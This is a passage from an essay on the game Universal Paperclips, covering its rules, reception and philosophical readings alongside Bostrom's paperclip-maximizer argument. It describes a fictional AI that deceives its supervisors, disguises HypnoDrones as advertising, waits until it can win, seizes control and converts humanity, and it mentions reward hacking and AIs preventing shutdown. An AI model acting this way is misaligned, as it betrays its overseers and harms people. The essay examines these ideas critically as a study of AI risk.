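The player now has much the same problem as the human supervisors in the first stage. The supervisors gave the AI Trust because more computing power made it more useful, and they lost control of it. The player gives probes more trust so that they can survive and multiply, and some of them turn against the AI. The critic in Vice calls this "a neat inversion". The player has little choice but to trust the probes, because a weakly designed fleet dies out.

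The player is better placed than the supervisors were. The player sees a warning in the log each time, and losing one probe in thirteen does little harm because the rest keep multiplying. The supervisors had a single AI and lost everything in one step. The causes also differ, since the AI never shared its supervisors' concern for people, while the probes start with the AI's goal and then lose it. In both cases, whoever gives the trust can't tell in advance where it will go wrong.

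Drift is also hard to reconcile with Bostrom's argument that an agent will protect its own goal. A superintelligence could store an exact copy of the goal and check every new probe against it, since digital data doesn't have to change when a machine copies it. The rules don't include this option, and giving probes more trust leads to more drift. This makes for a better game but doesn't explain why such a capable AI would accept the drift.

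Venkat Arun, of the University of Texas at Austin's computer science department, suggests that the drift could come from natural selection, which he argues would take over without a central authority to enforce the goal. One machine might put slightly more energy into copying itself and slightly less into making clips, and another might save material by making the clips smaller. Machines that copied themselves more effectively would eventually outnumber the others. This explains how goals could change across a fleet spread over billions of light years, where orders take a long time to arrive, but not why drift would increase with probe trust, as it does in the game.

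### The war with the Drifters

When the number of Drifters passes a million, they start attacking, and combat becomes available as an eighth ability. In the 20-point design above, a player might free six points by cutting replication from seven to four and each kind of production from two to one, then put five into combat and one into speed.

Game designer Bennett Foddy made the small animated display of the battles. Its code is also in the adaptation *Machine Learning Simulator* and can be read on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and software. The numbers in that version, given here, may differ from those in Lantz's own. Each side has at most 200 ships, and each ship stands for one hundredth of the smaller population. If there are fewer Drifters than probes, destroying 100 Drifter ships can therefore wipe out as many Drifters as existed when the battle began. The war continues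 because probes keep turning into Drifters.

Ships fight when they are in the same small square of the display. The code makes a random roll for each ship, and the chance of dying depends on the numbers on each side. With one ship against one, a Drifter dies if:

combat × (0.15r + 0.1) × 0.5 > 0.5

Here r is a random number between 0 and 1. The chances work out as follows:

| Points in combat | Chance that the Drifter dies on one roll |
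|---|---|
| 4 | 0% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 6 | 56% |
| 8 | 83% |

The player's probe has a 43% chance of dying on each roll, whatever its combat score. These figures fit the wiki's advice to put six to eight points in combat. The number of probes also matters. A probe with four points can't destroy a Drifter alone, but two such probes fighting one Drifter have an 83% chance of destroying it on each roll.

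A later project, The OODA Loop, lets fast probes dodge. OODA is a military abbreviation for "observe, orient, decide, act". In a one-on-one fight, one point in speed cuts the chance that the player's ship dies from 43% to 20% per roll, and two points cut it to zero.

The player gains a resource called honor by winning battles, one unit for each Drifter ship in the battle, and loses one unit for each of their own ships in a defeat. Another project names the battles after those of the Napoleonic Wars, such as Austerlitz and Waterloo, and lets the player use honor to raise the limit on probe trust. More trust then causes more drift, which leads to more battles, and winning them earns the honor to raise the limit again.

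### The Emperor's offer

Once the AI has explored the whole universe and turned all the available matter into clips, the Emperor of Drift sends it a message through a series of seven free projects, in the same list where the player has been buying upgrades. The message begins "Greetings, ClipMaker..." and admits that the Drifters have lost. The Emperor calls the AI "obedient and powerful" and the Drifters "quarrelsome and weak", but points out that the AI has no matter left to use, and therefore no purpose.

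The word "obedient" fits the AI, even though it took the world from its supervisors, if it was obeying its goal rather than the people who set that goal.

The Emperor offers the AI exile in a new world, where it can go on making paperclips, and asks it to leave what remains of this one to the Drifters. A player who accepts starts the game again with a small advantage. The player can use 300,000 operations to enter a universe with 10% more demand for paperclips, or 300,000 creativity to enter a simulated universe where the AI produces creativity 10% faster.

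The critic in Vice thinks an AI that accepts the Emperor's offer has recognised its goal as arbitrary and chosen to treat it as a game. That describes the player well, but a paperclip maximizer could accept for a simpler reason. It could make another 3 × 10^55 clips in a new universe, far more than it could get by scrapping its own machinery. If its goal is to make as many clips as possible anywhere, and it believes the Emperor, it should go. If only clips in this universe count, or simulated clips are worthless, it may do better to stay. The original instruction to make paperclips doesn't settle the question, because nobody had reason to consider other universes when the AI was running a small business.

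The critic also sees the Drifters as a sign that pursuing any goal helps to defeat it, but the rules don't really support this. The AI loses probes and time to the Drifters but still converts the whole universe, and a player who rejects their offer permanently gets rid of value drift with one free project.

### Dismantling the machine

After rejecting the offer, the player can make more clips only from the AI's own parts. The player first gives up some memory, then dismantles the probes, the drones and the factories. The player then dismantles the strategy engine that ran the tournaments, followed by the quantum computer, the processors and the remaining memory. Most of these steps cost 100,000 operations, so the AI has to keep enough of itself running to dismantle the rest. According to the wiki, the player can no longer restart the game after dismantling the quantum computer.

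As this happens, the panels on the screen disappear one after another, which the critic in Vice found "close to body horror". The game began with a counter and one button, and by the third stage the screen was crowded with panels for manufacturing, computing, the swarm, space exploration, probe design and combat. At the end of the critic's game, the screen showed 30 septendecillion paperclips, 92 inches of wire and the original button. Each click uses one inch, so the player makes the last 92 clips by hand.

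An ordinary JavaScript number can't record those clicks. As 50 Years of Text Games explains, the language stores whole numbers exactly only up to about 9 quadrillion. Near 3 × 10^55, the numbers it can store are about 5 × 10^39 apart, so adding a single clip doesn't change the stored total. Lantz therefore wrote code that overwrites individual characters of the displayed total as growth slows at the end.

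The AI needed to survive only so that it could make more paperclips. Once there is no other matter left to convert, its parts are more useful as clips than as machinery, so it takes itself apart. This is consistent with instrumental convergence, even though avoiding shutdown is one of the standard sub-goals. A person playing as the AI may well be reluctant to do this, though Bostrom's machine would have no reason to be.

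### What the game never shows

The game never explains what happens to the people, with no message reporting a death and no counter showing how many remain. The critic in Vice assumes that the AI turns them into paperclips along with everything else on Earth, and the rules hardly allow another reading, since Space Exploration requires the matter counter to reach zero.

The scale of the game's numbers helps to hide the people. If 7.5 billion people weigh an average of 50 kilograms, their combined mass is about 3.8 × 10^14 grams. The 2,296 harvester drones on the screen described earlier gather that much in less than a tenth of a second, and it is far too little to visibly change a counter that starts at 6.00 octillion grams.

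The game doesn't show whether the probes destroy anyone else in space. Their hazards are dust, junk, radiation and decay, and their only enemies are the rebel Drifters, so the universe may have no one else in it. The critic imagines probes dismantling whole civilisations while Drifters try to warn the planets in their path, but none of this is in the game. The disappearance of people on Earth is clearer, because the player has spent hours selling to them and working for their trust.

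The omission suits a game that shows only what matters for making paperclips, and it makes the AI's indifference more disturbing to a player who notices. But a player who is busy balancing solar farms can miss the deaths altogether. The game's memorials are for the AI's own probes. The player can commission a threnody, or song of mourning, for the heroes of a lost battle. The player can also build the Monument to the Driftwar Fallen, which earns 50,000 honor and requires 50 nonillion clips, as many as the AI could make from about 8,000 Earths.

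## How players and the press received the game, 2017 to 2019

Frank Lantz started *Universal Paperclips* to learn JavaScript, planning to spend a weekend making a clicker game. Adam Rogers reported in WIRED in October 2017 that the project "took over" Lantz's brain and lasted nine months.

### How Lantz made it

Lantz directed the Game Center at New York University. He had founded Area/Code, a social games studio that Zynga bought in 2011, according to GamesBeat's *This clicker game lets you take over the world with paper clips*. Zynga made *FarmVille*, the kind of game that Bogost attacked with *Cow Clicker*, so Lantz knew that business firsthand. He left its methods out of *Universal Paperclips*, which, as 50 Years of Text Games points out, has no in-game purchases, no prompts to recruit friends, and an ending.

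Frank Lantz, the designer of Universal Paperclips, told the New Yorker that he chose the clicker genre partly "as a contrarian", because people thought of it as "gutter culture" (quoted in Wordshore, 2019, *The unclicked life is not worth living*). He added that such games are easy to make and as addictive as slot machines.

In Y Combinator's podcast interview *Frank Lantz* (2018), Lantz recalled that he had started designing a clicker game before he saw how well Bostrom's paperclip machine would suit it. He already knew the idea from LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. He modeled the rules on *Kittens Game* and told GamesBeat that he wanted the same kind of overlapping systems in something "smaller and more focused".

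Once Lantz had the theme, the plot followed quickly. In PCGamesInsider.biz's interview *Going where no clicker game has gone before*, he said he knew from the beginning that the AI would cure cancer and bring world peace to win over its keepers, then throw it all away as soon as it could. To get from one step to the next, he asked himself what a great storyteller would do. In the GamesBeat article, he named the game writer Erik Wolpaw and the authors Ted Chiang and Jorge Luis Borges as examples.

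His wife Hilary helped with the equations, and Bennett Foddy, the designer of the running game *QWOP*, helped with the space battles. The song of mourning for the lost probes is "Riversong", a 1971 track by the electronic duo Tonto's Expanding Head Band.

### 450,000 players in eleven days

Lantz released the game on 9 October 2017 and shared the link on Twitter. WIRED reported that 450,000 people played it in the first 11 days and that most of them finished it. 50 Years of Text Games gives a later total of two million players, but doesn't explain who counted them or how.

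This popularity led Lantz to make a paid phone version, with the tagline "You won't be able to stop". The game's entry on Grouvee, a site where players log and rate games, dates the iPhone version to 13 November 2017, five weeks after the browser game. A player in Wordshore's discussion paid $1.99 for it and thought it was worth the money. Lantz kept the browser version free because he wanted as many people as possible to play it. The *Universal Paperclips* website still offers it, along with links to the phone versions and a T-shirt shop.

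The Verge included Universal Paperclips in *The 15 best video games of 2017*. Polygon ranked it 37th in *The 50 best games of 2017* and, two years later, 67th in *The 100 best games of the decade*. In 2018 the Webby Awards, which honour work on the internet, nominated it in the category for strategy and simulation games. The players who rated it on Grouvee liked it but were less impressed. Their 74 ratings average 3.65 out of 5, and 57 are threes or fours.

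### What six early articles told readers

Reviewers mostly agreed that the game was hard to stop playing but disagreed about what it meant. Six early articles show the range. Vice published three of them, and GamesBeat, PCGamesInsider.biz and Rock Paper Shotgun published one each.

Of the six articles, only the three in Vice explain Bostrom's argument. PCGamesInsider.biz gives it one sentence and doesn't name him, while GamesBeat and Rock Paper Shotgun say little more than that the player is an AI obsessed with paperclips. The Rock Paper Shotgun article and one of the Vice articles are mainly about how compulsive the game is. The Vice writer quotes Bostrom at length, then returns to his own inability to stop playing.

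Six articles are too few to represent the whole press. The two about compulsion also came out on 10 October, the day after the release, so their writers could have played the game for only one evening.

### A warning about AI

In Vice's *This Game About Paperclips Will Make You Ponder the Apocalypse*, Bruno Dias argued that the game is about AI. He quoted Bostrom's 2003 passage and wrote that the reason for worry is that "our bodies are made out of matter and so are paperclips". Dias called this "dangerous orthogonality", though the point about matter is instrumental convergence.

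Dias found the thought experiment and the clicker game so well matched that the combination alone would have made "a fun gag". He thought the game was worth playing because it keeps adding and removing whole systems, which makes each leap in technology feel important. Rogers also took the AI seriously in WIRED, where Eliezer Yudkowsky said the game got the core of the idea about right.

In *Bostrom's Basilisk*, a reviewer for the digital arts organisation Rhizome questioned whether the player is the AI. The reviewer argued that after a few hours, playing feels more like being an amateur researcher who lets a "boxed" AI, one that its makers keep isolated, use some of the researcher's computer. The game does run on the player's own machine. On this reading, the player resembles the handlers in Bostrom's paper whom a superintelligence persuades to let it out.

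Some players noticed that the game had changed what they wanted. On MetaFilter, the day after the release, one marvelled at how easily it had moved them from wanting to sell paperclips to people to wanting to turn the whole planet into paperclips, presumably including those people. In Wordshore's discussion, a player responded to the view that it is silly to suppose an AI would destroy the universe for paperclips by pointing out that the game had just persuaded people to do so because they wanted a number to go up.

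Another player there replied that no superintelligent AI would bother with a task harder than "hacking its reward function", which means changing its own score directly. This is a fair objection if the AI cares about its score, but one that cares about paperclips would gain nothing from a false count. Players of *Universal Paperclips* had found similar shortcuts on the first day. One who had bought too many processors opened the browser's programming console and typed two lines of code to swap ten of them for memory.

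### Players who could not stop

Emanuel Maiberg wrote in Vice that he opened the game in bed from Lantz's link on Twitter, played until 2 am and woke at about 4 am to play more. He was delighted when an upgrade began buying the wire he had been restocking by hand. He read a lot about AI and knew where the paperclip idea came from, but he wrote that he couldn't work out "what Lantz is trying to say". He compared himself to someone who watches *Apocalypse Now* to get excited about war.

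In the game, Maiberg had made about 353 million paperclips and was worth about 50 million dollars. He still had money, so he hadn't yet released the HypnoDrones, which remove it from the game. He was looking for the game's meaning before the AI had taken over, and he wrote that he might be moments away from finding out what the joke was.

In Rock Paper Shotgun's *Paperclips is a scary clicker game about an ambitious AI*, Brendan Caldwell wrote that he had meant to take a quick look but ended up watching public demand reach 886%. He enjoyed not knowing what that meant for the world, and guessed that the AI might be keeping people alive just so that they could buy more paperclips. The game's second stage rules this out, since the AI stops selling paperclips. When Caldwell asked why people find AI frightening, Lantz joked that AIs sneak into bedrooms at night to steal prescription medicine.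 He also said that AIs are "like us but not us" and remind people that they too may be only matter following rules.

Some reviewers were surprised to enjoy a clicker game at all. How-To Geek's reviewer had sneered at the genre while putting another fifty hours into *Skyrim*, a large fantasy game, but admitted to having been wrong in *a clicker game about paperclips changed how i think about gaming*.

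Players could also become absorbed in the game without seeing any point to it. One MetaFilter user who had mined the whole Earth asked, "What is the lesson again?" and gave up eighteen minutes later, on learning that the next task was to explore the universe. Another finished the game and couldn't decide whether it was a terrible waste of time or the most satisfying game they had ever played.

*Cow Clicker* had already raised the question of whether a designer can criticise a compulsive system by building another one. 50 Years of Text Games quotes an essay that raises the same question about *Universal Paperclips*. Lantz's best defence is that his game ends. In Wordshore's discussion, one player said that it took over their life for a few days "but at least it ended". The same player had seen a farewell message from a fan of *Kittens Game*, which never really finishes. The fan was quitting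 after three or four years because the game had become an unhealthy addiction.

### Capitalism

PCGamesInsider.biz described the final screen as "the ultimate conclusion of consumerism". When the interviewer asked Lantz whether this reading was correct, he said that "all of those themes are in there" but that he had no specific message to convey. He was interested in the relationship between what people can do and what they should do.

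50 Years of Text Games quotes a critic who compared the AI to financial markets, calling them "a distributed intelligence we can't control" that is taking over the planet for profit. In Wordshore's discussion, one player saw the AI as a metaphor for American crony capitalism, and another had always taken the game as a comment on bitcoin.

The first stage, with its takeovers and gifts to the supervisors, supports this reading well. The later stages fit it less well because nobody buys or uses the paperclips. PCGamesInsider.biz avoids this problem partly by mistakenly describing the Drifters as "other galactic races" that the player defeats. The Drifters are the AI's own probes, so the war happens because the AI loses control of them, not because it is conquering new territory.

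The comparison with markets is stronger than the one with consumerism because it doesn't depend on anyone wanting the paperclips. A market can reward companies for pursuing profit whether or not people benefit, just as the game rewards the player for making clips.

### Desire

In the longest of Vice's three articles, the critic calls the game "a meditation on what it means to desire" and one of the most emotional experiences they had had with a video game. As a friend watched the last of the game's universe disappear, he messaged the critic to ask them to hold his hand.

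The critic argues that players shut out most of the world to concentrate on one goal, and may not notice when that goal no longer matches what they want. When the goal runs out, they become aware again of everything they had ignored. The critic sees the same pattern in institutions. People build markets to become prosperous and media companies to learn the truth, but then give these institutions narrower targets and get results the founders would have hated.

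The article describes a kind of misalignment in which institutions take the place of the machine, so it is close to both the AI reading and the capitalist one. It goes too far in claiming that all goals are self-defeating because people eventually run out of whatever they use to pursue them. That is true of making as many paperclips as possible, but a person can have a cup of tea without using up the world's tea.

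A player on MetaFilter watched the creativity counter climb while the AI made paperclips and wondered whether it was a hint to quit their job and do something they enjoyed.

### The New Yorker essay and later views

By the end of 2018, Lantz was less sure that players had taken away what he intended. He told Y Combinator that he wanted the game to hypnotise people and then let them lean back and wonder what else in their lives worked the same way. When the interviewer asked whether the average player did this, Lantz replied, "Maybe I'm painting a picture of something that's not really happening."

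In a March 2019 New Yorker essay, Neima Jahromi found "unexpected philosophical depths" in the game. Lantz told Jahromi that his success was partly due to timing: "The meme weather was good for me." He said there had been "just enough public discussion of A.I. safety in the air". Public interest in AI plausibly helped, since it gave reviewers something to write about beyond the clicking, but it can explain only part of the game's popularity, because *Cookie Clicker* had spread widely in 2013 without it.

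Jahromi also reported that a young filmmaker, Alberto Roldán, had found the game through Facebook and was close to finishing a draft of a film script. Roldán wanted to give the story human characters, and he recognised the supervisors who accept the AI's gifts as "hyper-rich tech titans" who don't question what has made them rich. The supervisors have no names or lines in the game, so a film would have had to invent most of their characterisation. A comment under Jayson_Virissimo's *The Unexpected Philosophical Depths of the Clicker Game Universal Paperclips* (2019), a LessWrong post linking to Jahromi's essay, reproduces the passage about the film.

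The press was still writing about the game in 2026. In September, *Universal Paperclips Turns AI Doom Into a Meditation* (Warren, 2026) recommended it to readers of the games magazine *Killscreen* and said that the joke "lands harder" now. Two months later, *Universal Paperclips Creator Blends Scrabble And Strategy In Towers Of Babble* (Kotzer, 2026) covered Lantz's new game. It still introduced him as the creator of *Universal Paperclips*, but called that game an "absurdist industrial simulator" and didn't mention AI.

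## What playing is said to teach that reading does not

Bostrom's paperclip passage explains in less than a minute that a very clever machine could have a silly goal, while *Universal Paperclips* takes hours to finish. Lantz thinks players also learn how it feels when an arbitrary goal takes them over, and that they get a feel for exponential growth. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the game helps people understand a mind very unlike a human one, and Matthew Schmalzer argues that players start to think like the machine. The evidence for these claims is what players and critics say about their own experience, which can show what the game feels like but not how much anyone learned.

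### Wanting paperclips

Lantz told WIRED that an addictive game shows people what it means to be "fully compelled by an arbitrary goal". This claim about people is easy to believe, since the rules of chess are reason enough for players to want to trap the other king. He went further in GamesBeat, saying that players experience what it is like to be "a disembodied intelligence that is ruthlessly pursuing an arbitrary goal". That claim needs more defending because it is about a machine.

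Players seem to adopt the game's goal as their own. Rhizome's critic noticed that people have to retrain themselves early on to maximise paperclips instead of money. A GamesBeat writer found, in *This paper clip sim will cause your next existential crisis*, that curing cancer and achieving world peace were "less achievements and more check boxes". That writer presumably cares more about curing cancer than about making paperclips, but for a few hours this made no difference to what they clicked.

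### Nguyen's theory of borrowed goals

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's theory of how this happens starts from Bernard Suits's 1978 definition of playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Marathon runners, for example, could reach the finish line more easily by taxi. They adopt the goal of getting there because they want to run, not because they especially want to be there.

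Nguyen, in *Games and the art of agency* (2019), calls this *striving play*. In ordinary life people choose a means because they want the end, whereas a striving player chooses an end because they want the activity of pursuing it. He describes friends opening a new board game and reading that whoever collects the most green tokens wins. Soon they are trying hard to collect tokens that nobody cared about a minute earlier, and when the game ends they scoop them all into a plastic bag. Nguyen calls such a goal a *disposable end*.

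The player has to care about the goal for this to work. A friend of Nguyen's was losing badly at Monopoly to his ten-year-old son, who kept giving him money so that he could enjoy bankrupting him again. The boy put off winning because he remembered that the point was to have fun. Adults who played this way would never get caught up in a close contest, because that requires forgetting for a while why they sat down to play. Carrigan (2023), in *It's all in the game though, right?*, quotes a line from Nguyen's book *Games: Agency as Art* (2020) in which the goal "must phenomenally engulf us", meaning that it has to fill the player's experience. If Nguyen is right, a player who keeps thinking about Bostrom while setting the price of a paperclip will learn less about compulsion than one who forgets about him.

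Nguyen concludes that game designers work in the medium of *agency*, which here means acting for reasons. They work with goals, abilities and obstacles as a painter works with paint. He cites the board game designer Reiner Knizia, who considers the scoring system his most important resource because it creates the players' motivations. Nguyen's *Précis of Games*, a summary of the book, compares games to a library. Books let people explore other people's ideas and feelings, while games let them try out ways of acting, such as calculation in chess, deceit in *Diplomacy* and rotating shapes in *Tetris*.

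Universal Paperclips suggests that a game can make players reason in a way that prose can only describe. A reader can understand that a paperclip maximizer would value world peace only as a means, yet go on valuing peace as before. A player who is short of Trust has to decide whether to save up for world peace or address global warming first. While deciding, the player weighs peace purely as a means. A novelist can take readers inside a character who thinks this way, but the readers don't have to make the character's decisions.

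Nguyen's idea differs from procedural rhetoric, because a player can borrow a goal completely without finding any argument in the rules.

### The player can stop, and the machine cannot

An obvious objection is that the player is only pretending. Nobody playing *Universal Paperclips* wants paperclips, and anyone can close the browser.

Nguyen distinguishes the goals players imagine having from the goals that guide their actions. Someone playing *Super Mario Brothers* may imagine wanting to rescue the princess, but they really want to win, and that desire determines which buttons they press. In Lantz's game, the paperclips are imaginary, but the number on the screen does go up, and the player really wants it to.

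People can also try hard to reach a goal they know is ridiculous, as Lantz's players did. Nguyen points to what he calls "stupid games", such as *Twister*, where the best part is falling over, but a fall is only funny if the player was trying to stay up.

The objection about stopping is harder to answer, and Nguyen's own theory explains why. He argues that a player has *layered agency*. The borrowed goal directs each move, but the whole person remains in the background and checks now and then whether the game is still fun. A fire alarm or a text from a friend in distress ends the game at once. A paperclip maximizer has only the layer that wants paperclips, so no alarm could make it stop caring about them.

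The ending of *Universal Paperclips* shows how the player differs from Bostrom's machine. Vice's critic used up 20 of the last inches of wire in a few seconds and felt "a rush of vertigo and guilt". The machine would have no reason to feel guilty about making paperclips. The return of the critic's own values is moving, but it counts against Lantz's bolder claim, because the player only knows what it is like for a goal to take over part of their mind while the rest remains.

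Millgram (2023), in *Coverage Shortfalls at the Library of Agency*, also points out that much of human life consists of working out which goals are worth having, while a game supplies the goal in advance. Outside games, people also have to notice unexpected reasons. Millgram had good reasons for a trip abroad until he found himself in quarantine because of the coronavirus. A chess player, by contrast, can't decline to move a rook on the grounds that castles are an ugly relic of feudalism. Most people would not enjoy a game that allowed this, so the collection of existing games has a "playability bias".

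Nguyen replies in *Games Unlike Life* that players do think about their goals when they choose which game to play. Millgram had already granted this but doubted that it helps much in practice, since most library users go straight to the book they came for.

Millgram complains that a player's goal is fixed and that most of what matters in the world cannot count as a reason against a move. That is a good warning about learning how to live from games, but these same limits are an advantage for learning about a paperclip maximizer. Bostrom's machine is always in the position that a chess player is in for an hour, so a game may suit this subject better than it suits most human ones.

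### Schmalzer's comparison with slot machines

Schmalzer reaches a similar conclusion by starting from how computers work. A program can only follow its code, so players have to adapt to it. He borrows the scholar Ted Friedman's idea that people who play video games learn to "think like a computer". Most games hide the program behind a story. *Super Mario Bros.* runs on numbers and rules, but the player sees a plumber in a magical kingdom. In *Universal Paperclips* the story matches the program, because the player plays as a computer and looks at numbers.

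Schmalzer finds a hint of this in the game's first line, "> Welcome to Universal Paperclips". In old operating systems such as DOS, the ">" sign meant the user could type a command. Here the player can't type anything, and the computer fills in the line.

Schmalzer then compares the game with slot machines. Natasha Dow Schüll, who studied gambling, wrote about what gamblers call the "machine zone", a trance in which they forget their worries and even their bodies. A slot machine produces it with a quick, effortless rhythm, and Schmalzer sees the same rhythm in the game's climbing numbers. Because the rate of increase also rises, the excitement never wears off and eventually feels normal. He puns on this by calling a number a "numb-er".

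It is also hard to say who is acting in both cases. The gambler presses a button and watches the reels, much as the paperclip player sets up factories and watches the total. The total keeps rising when the player leaves the room, and the player may keep thinking about it. Schüll wrote that a gambling machine is meant to play the gambler "to extinction", meaning until the money runs out, and the paperclip maximizer similarly continues until it has used up the universe.

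This fits the long waits better than the rest of the game. Gamblers can't get better at a slot machine, because it pays out by chance, but planning matters in *Universal Paperclips*. The WIRED reporter, Adam Rogers, misallocated his resources and spent hours making paperclips with no way to get enough memory for the HypnoDrones. A gambler in the machine zone has stopped planning, whereas Bostrom's superintelligence plans better than any human. Schmalzer's phrase "thinking like the machine" covers both following rules in a daze and pursuing a goal cleverly, and only the second has much to do with the danger Bostrom described. Schmalzer's evidence for the daze is also thin, consisting of his own reading of the game and the headlines of three reviews that call it addictive.

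Schmalzer takes back part of the argument at the end. A computer doesn't need a screen, a mouse or a button labelled "Make Paperclip" to interact with itself. They translate between the computer and the player, which keeps the player at a distance from what the computer is doing. Removing them wouldn't help, because nobody could play a game without an interface. Player and computer therefore remain inaccessible to each other, and the player never has the computer's point of view. He thinks players can still learn about the connection between the two, and about how computers encourage people to think and act in certain ways.

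Rhizome's critic reached a similar conclusion by playing, and felt more like someone lending the AI a computer than like the AI itself. After a few more hours, the critic wondered whether Lantz was himself an algorithm that drained the brains of entranced humans. A friend who was also playing texted, "my eyes hurt".

### When all the game shows is the hook

*Universal Paperclips* might show only that Lantz is good at hooking people. *Cookie Clicker* has no AI in it, but someone who can't stop playing it all night also knows what it is like to keep trying to increase an arbitrary number.

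50 Years of Text Games quotes Lantz comparing games to paintings. People look at things all day without thinking about it. In front of a painting they only look, and then they can step back and notice how looking works. He hopes a game can do the same for wanting, so that players become absorbed in a goal they didn't invent and then ask what happened to them.

By this account, getting hooked is only half of the lesson. Players must also step back and reflect on their own, while the game pulls them back in. Lantz later admitted that he might be imagining this. The story about an AI probably helps, because it gives players who step back something to compare themselves with, which *Cookie Clicker* does not.

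Nguyen's work suggests that the comparison matters outside games. His book *The Score* (2026) is about *value capture*, which happens when an institution offers people a simple, usually numerical version of something they care about and they start pursuing that version instead. For example, someone buys a step counter to get healthier and ends up caring about steps. In Prospect's interview *C Thi Nguyen* (2026), he says this happened to him as a young philosopher. He wanted to climb the published rankings of departments and journals, stopped working on the questions he cared about and nearly left philosophy out of boredom. Value capture resembles misalignment, but in a person rather than a machine.

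A game is safer than a ranking because players can drop its goal when they stop playing. Someone who closes the tab no longer wants paperclips, while an academic can't opt out of rankings that way. But Nguyen warns in his *Précis* that people may come to expect the clarity of a game everywhere else. Games also let players treat everything as an instrument, and he worries less about games producing serial killers than "Wall Street bankers". The philosopher Elisabeth Camp thinks the line between games and life is even weaker. She argues in *Agency, Stability, and Permeability in "Games"* that human motives shift all the time, so games look more like life than Nguyen allows, and both look riskier.

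A hooked player could therefore learn that having one clear number to raise is very pleasant, which is the opposite of what Lantz intended. Nguyen hopes that people who judge a game afterwards as an experience, and not by their score, get some practice at stepping back. One student who heard him speak put the question "Is this the game you really want to be playing?" on her phone screen as a reminder.

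### Yudkowsky on a mind that is not human

Yudkowsky told WIRED that it is important to make people understand what it is like to be something "very, very, very not human". If humanity dies out, he said, its tombstone might record that people "didn't really understand what it's like to be a paperclip maximizer".

In an interview with the science journalist John Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he had explained why this might take more than an essay. "Nonfiction conveys knowledge and fiction conveys experience," he said. He could use diagrams to explain a proof of Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, but to convey how it feels to reason that way, he would have to write a story about someone doing it.

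Rhizome's critic describes Bostrom's machine as a black box whose logic humans could never fathom. If that were true, no game could help players understand it. Yudkowsky, however, told WIRED that the AI isn't doing anything people can't understand, and that "you have a genuine disagreement on values". On his view, anyone can follow the machine's reasoning by adopting its goal in place of their own, and a game gets people to do that. Players need to understand only why the machine acts as it does, not what, if anything, it feels, so the distance Schmalzer describes between player and computer does little to weaken Yudkowsky's claim.

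Yudkowsky particularly liked the AI's patience. It builds the HypnoDrones but doesn't release them until it is ready, and there is no long war with humanity because a smarter opponent wins. This describes the plot well, but players may not learn patience from it. The rules don't let them release the drones before they have 100 Trust, so they can't strike too early, get caught and lose. A player who thought about it might realise that a clever AI would wait anyway, but a reader could realise that too.

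The game is better at conveying indifference. Nobody tells players to stop thinking about the people who buy their paperclips, so those who do stop discover something about themselves. This comes closer to what Yudkowsky wanted than the HypnoDrones do.

### Feeling exponential growth

Lantz told GamesBeat that the human brain isn't designed to understand exponential growth intuitively. He said a good clicker game lets people take hold of these patterns and "feel the weight of them".

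How well this works depends on which number the player is watching. The game writes out the total number of paperclips in full. Schmalzer contrasts a nine-digit total near the end of the first stage with the 56 digits on the final screen. The number is about six times as long, but the quantity has grown by a factor of more than 10^46. Each extra digit takes about 3.3 doublings, so if the total doubled at a steady rate, the player would see the number get longer at a steady rate too, and exponential growth would look calm and regular.

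In Universal Paperclips, the percentage of the universe explored stays at zero for a long time and then rises quickly to 100%. Rogers wrote that the change in the game's numbers "takes forever, and then happens all at once". A reader can learn this from a table in a few seconds, but a player spends hours looking at zeros and concluding that nothing is happening.

Vice's critic wasn't convinced that the game gets growth right. It is full of bottlenecks and plateaus, and a player who buys the wrong upgrades may have to leave it running for days, which the critic called "hardly the runaway exponential growth the Singularitarians foretell". Rogers was stuck like this when he interviewed Lantz, who blamed his own design and told him to cheat by typing a command that added ten units of memory.

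Real growth also runs into shortages, so an uneven climb may teach more than a smooth one. But Lantz chose when the shortages come and how long they last to give the game a good rhythm, so players can't tell which of their impressions come from the mathematics of doubling and which from his pacing. It would take experiments to show whether playing the game makes them better at judging growth elsewhere.

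### A vivid story is not a likely one

People who have destroyed the world in a game may find it easier to believe that an AI could do so. Yudkowsky gave Horgan a reason to distrust that feeling: extra details can make a story sound more plausible even though they make it less probable. In 1982, one group of experts at a forecasting congress estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland together with a complete breakdown of diplomatic relations with the Soviet Union. A separate group estimated the probability of the breakdown alone. The first group gave the higher figure, although two events can't be more probable together than either is alone. Psychologists call this mistake the *conjunction fallacy*.

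The story in *Universal Paperclips* has many steps. Even if it needed only six, from the first computer upgrade to the takeover, and each had an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance of all six would be about 26%. Someone who has just played through them, and found every purchase sensible at the time, is unlikely to notice that the whole sequence is much less likely than any single step.

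Yudkowsky told WIRED that the paperclips are there to express the orthogonality thesis, not to suggest that a paperclip factory is likely to have the world's most advanced AI, so the details don't have to be probable. But a game can't establish the thesis. Lantz wrote rules under which a brilliant machine wants only paperclips, and a player learns that those rules are consistent. Whether a real mind could be like that depends on arguments that the game doesn't contain.

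Rhizome's critic doubts the scenario, asking how likely it is that an AI capable of such intricate planning would fail to interpret its makers' intentions. Bostrom's answer, that a machine could understand those intentions and not care about them, adequately meets this objection. The critic also predicts that an advanced AI would keep humans as a resource and would only have to give them something to click. This is also a guess, but a designer could easily build a clicker game in which the winning strategy is to keep everybody alive and clicking, and its players might come away as convinced as Lantz's were.

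## How the game's AI compares with AI systems built since

Lantz based the AI's strategy closely on the argument about paperclip maximizers, but departed from it more in how he wrote the humans. The table compares the game with Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's versions of the argument.

| Feature | *Universal Paperclips* | The argument |
|---|---|---|
| Where the goal comes from | The first screen gives it to the player | A programmers' mistake in Bostrom's 2003 paper, or training that goes wrong in Yudkowsky's later account |
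| Whether the goal stays fixed | The AI keeps it, but some of its probes lose it | The AI protects it, because a new goal would mean fewer paperclips |
| How the AI gains power | It earns Trust and money, then takes matter | It improves its own intelligence and seeks matter and energy |
| Whether it hides its plans | It passes off the HypnoDrones as advertising | It gives no warning until it can win |
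| How humans respond | They reward it and accept its gifts | They might switch it off, so it makes sure they can't |
| How fast humans lose control | With one click, after hours of supervision | Probably quickly, once the AI is far more intelligent than they are |

### Where the game departs from the argument

Even the goal of the game's AI differs slightly from that of the machine Yudkowsky and others define in *Paperclip maximizer*. That machine is an agent that always prefers the action it expects to lead to more paperclips existing. In their more detailed version, each clip counts for as many seconds as it lasts. The game counts a clip once, when the AI makes it, and the total doesn't fall if the player then spends that clip on a factory.

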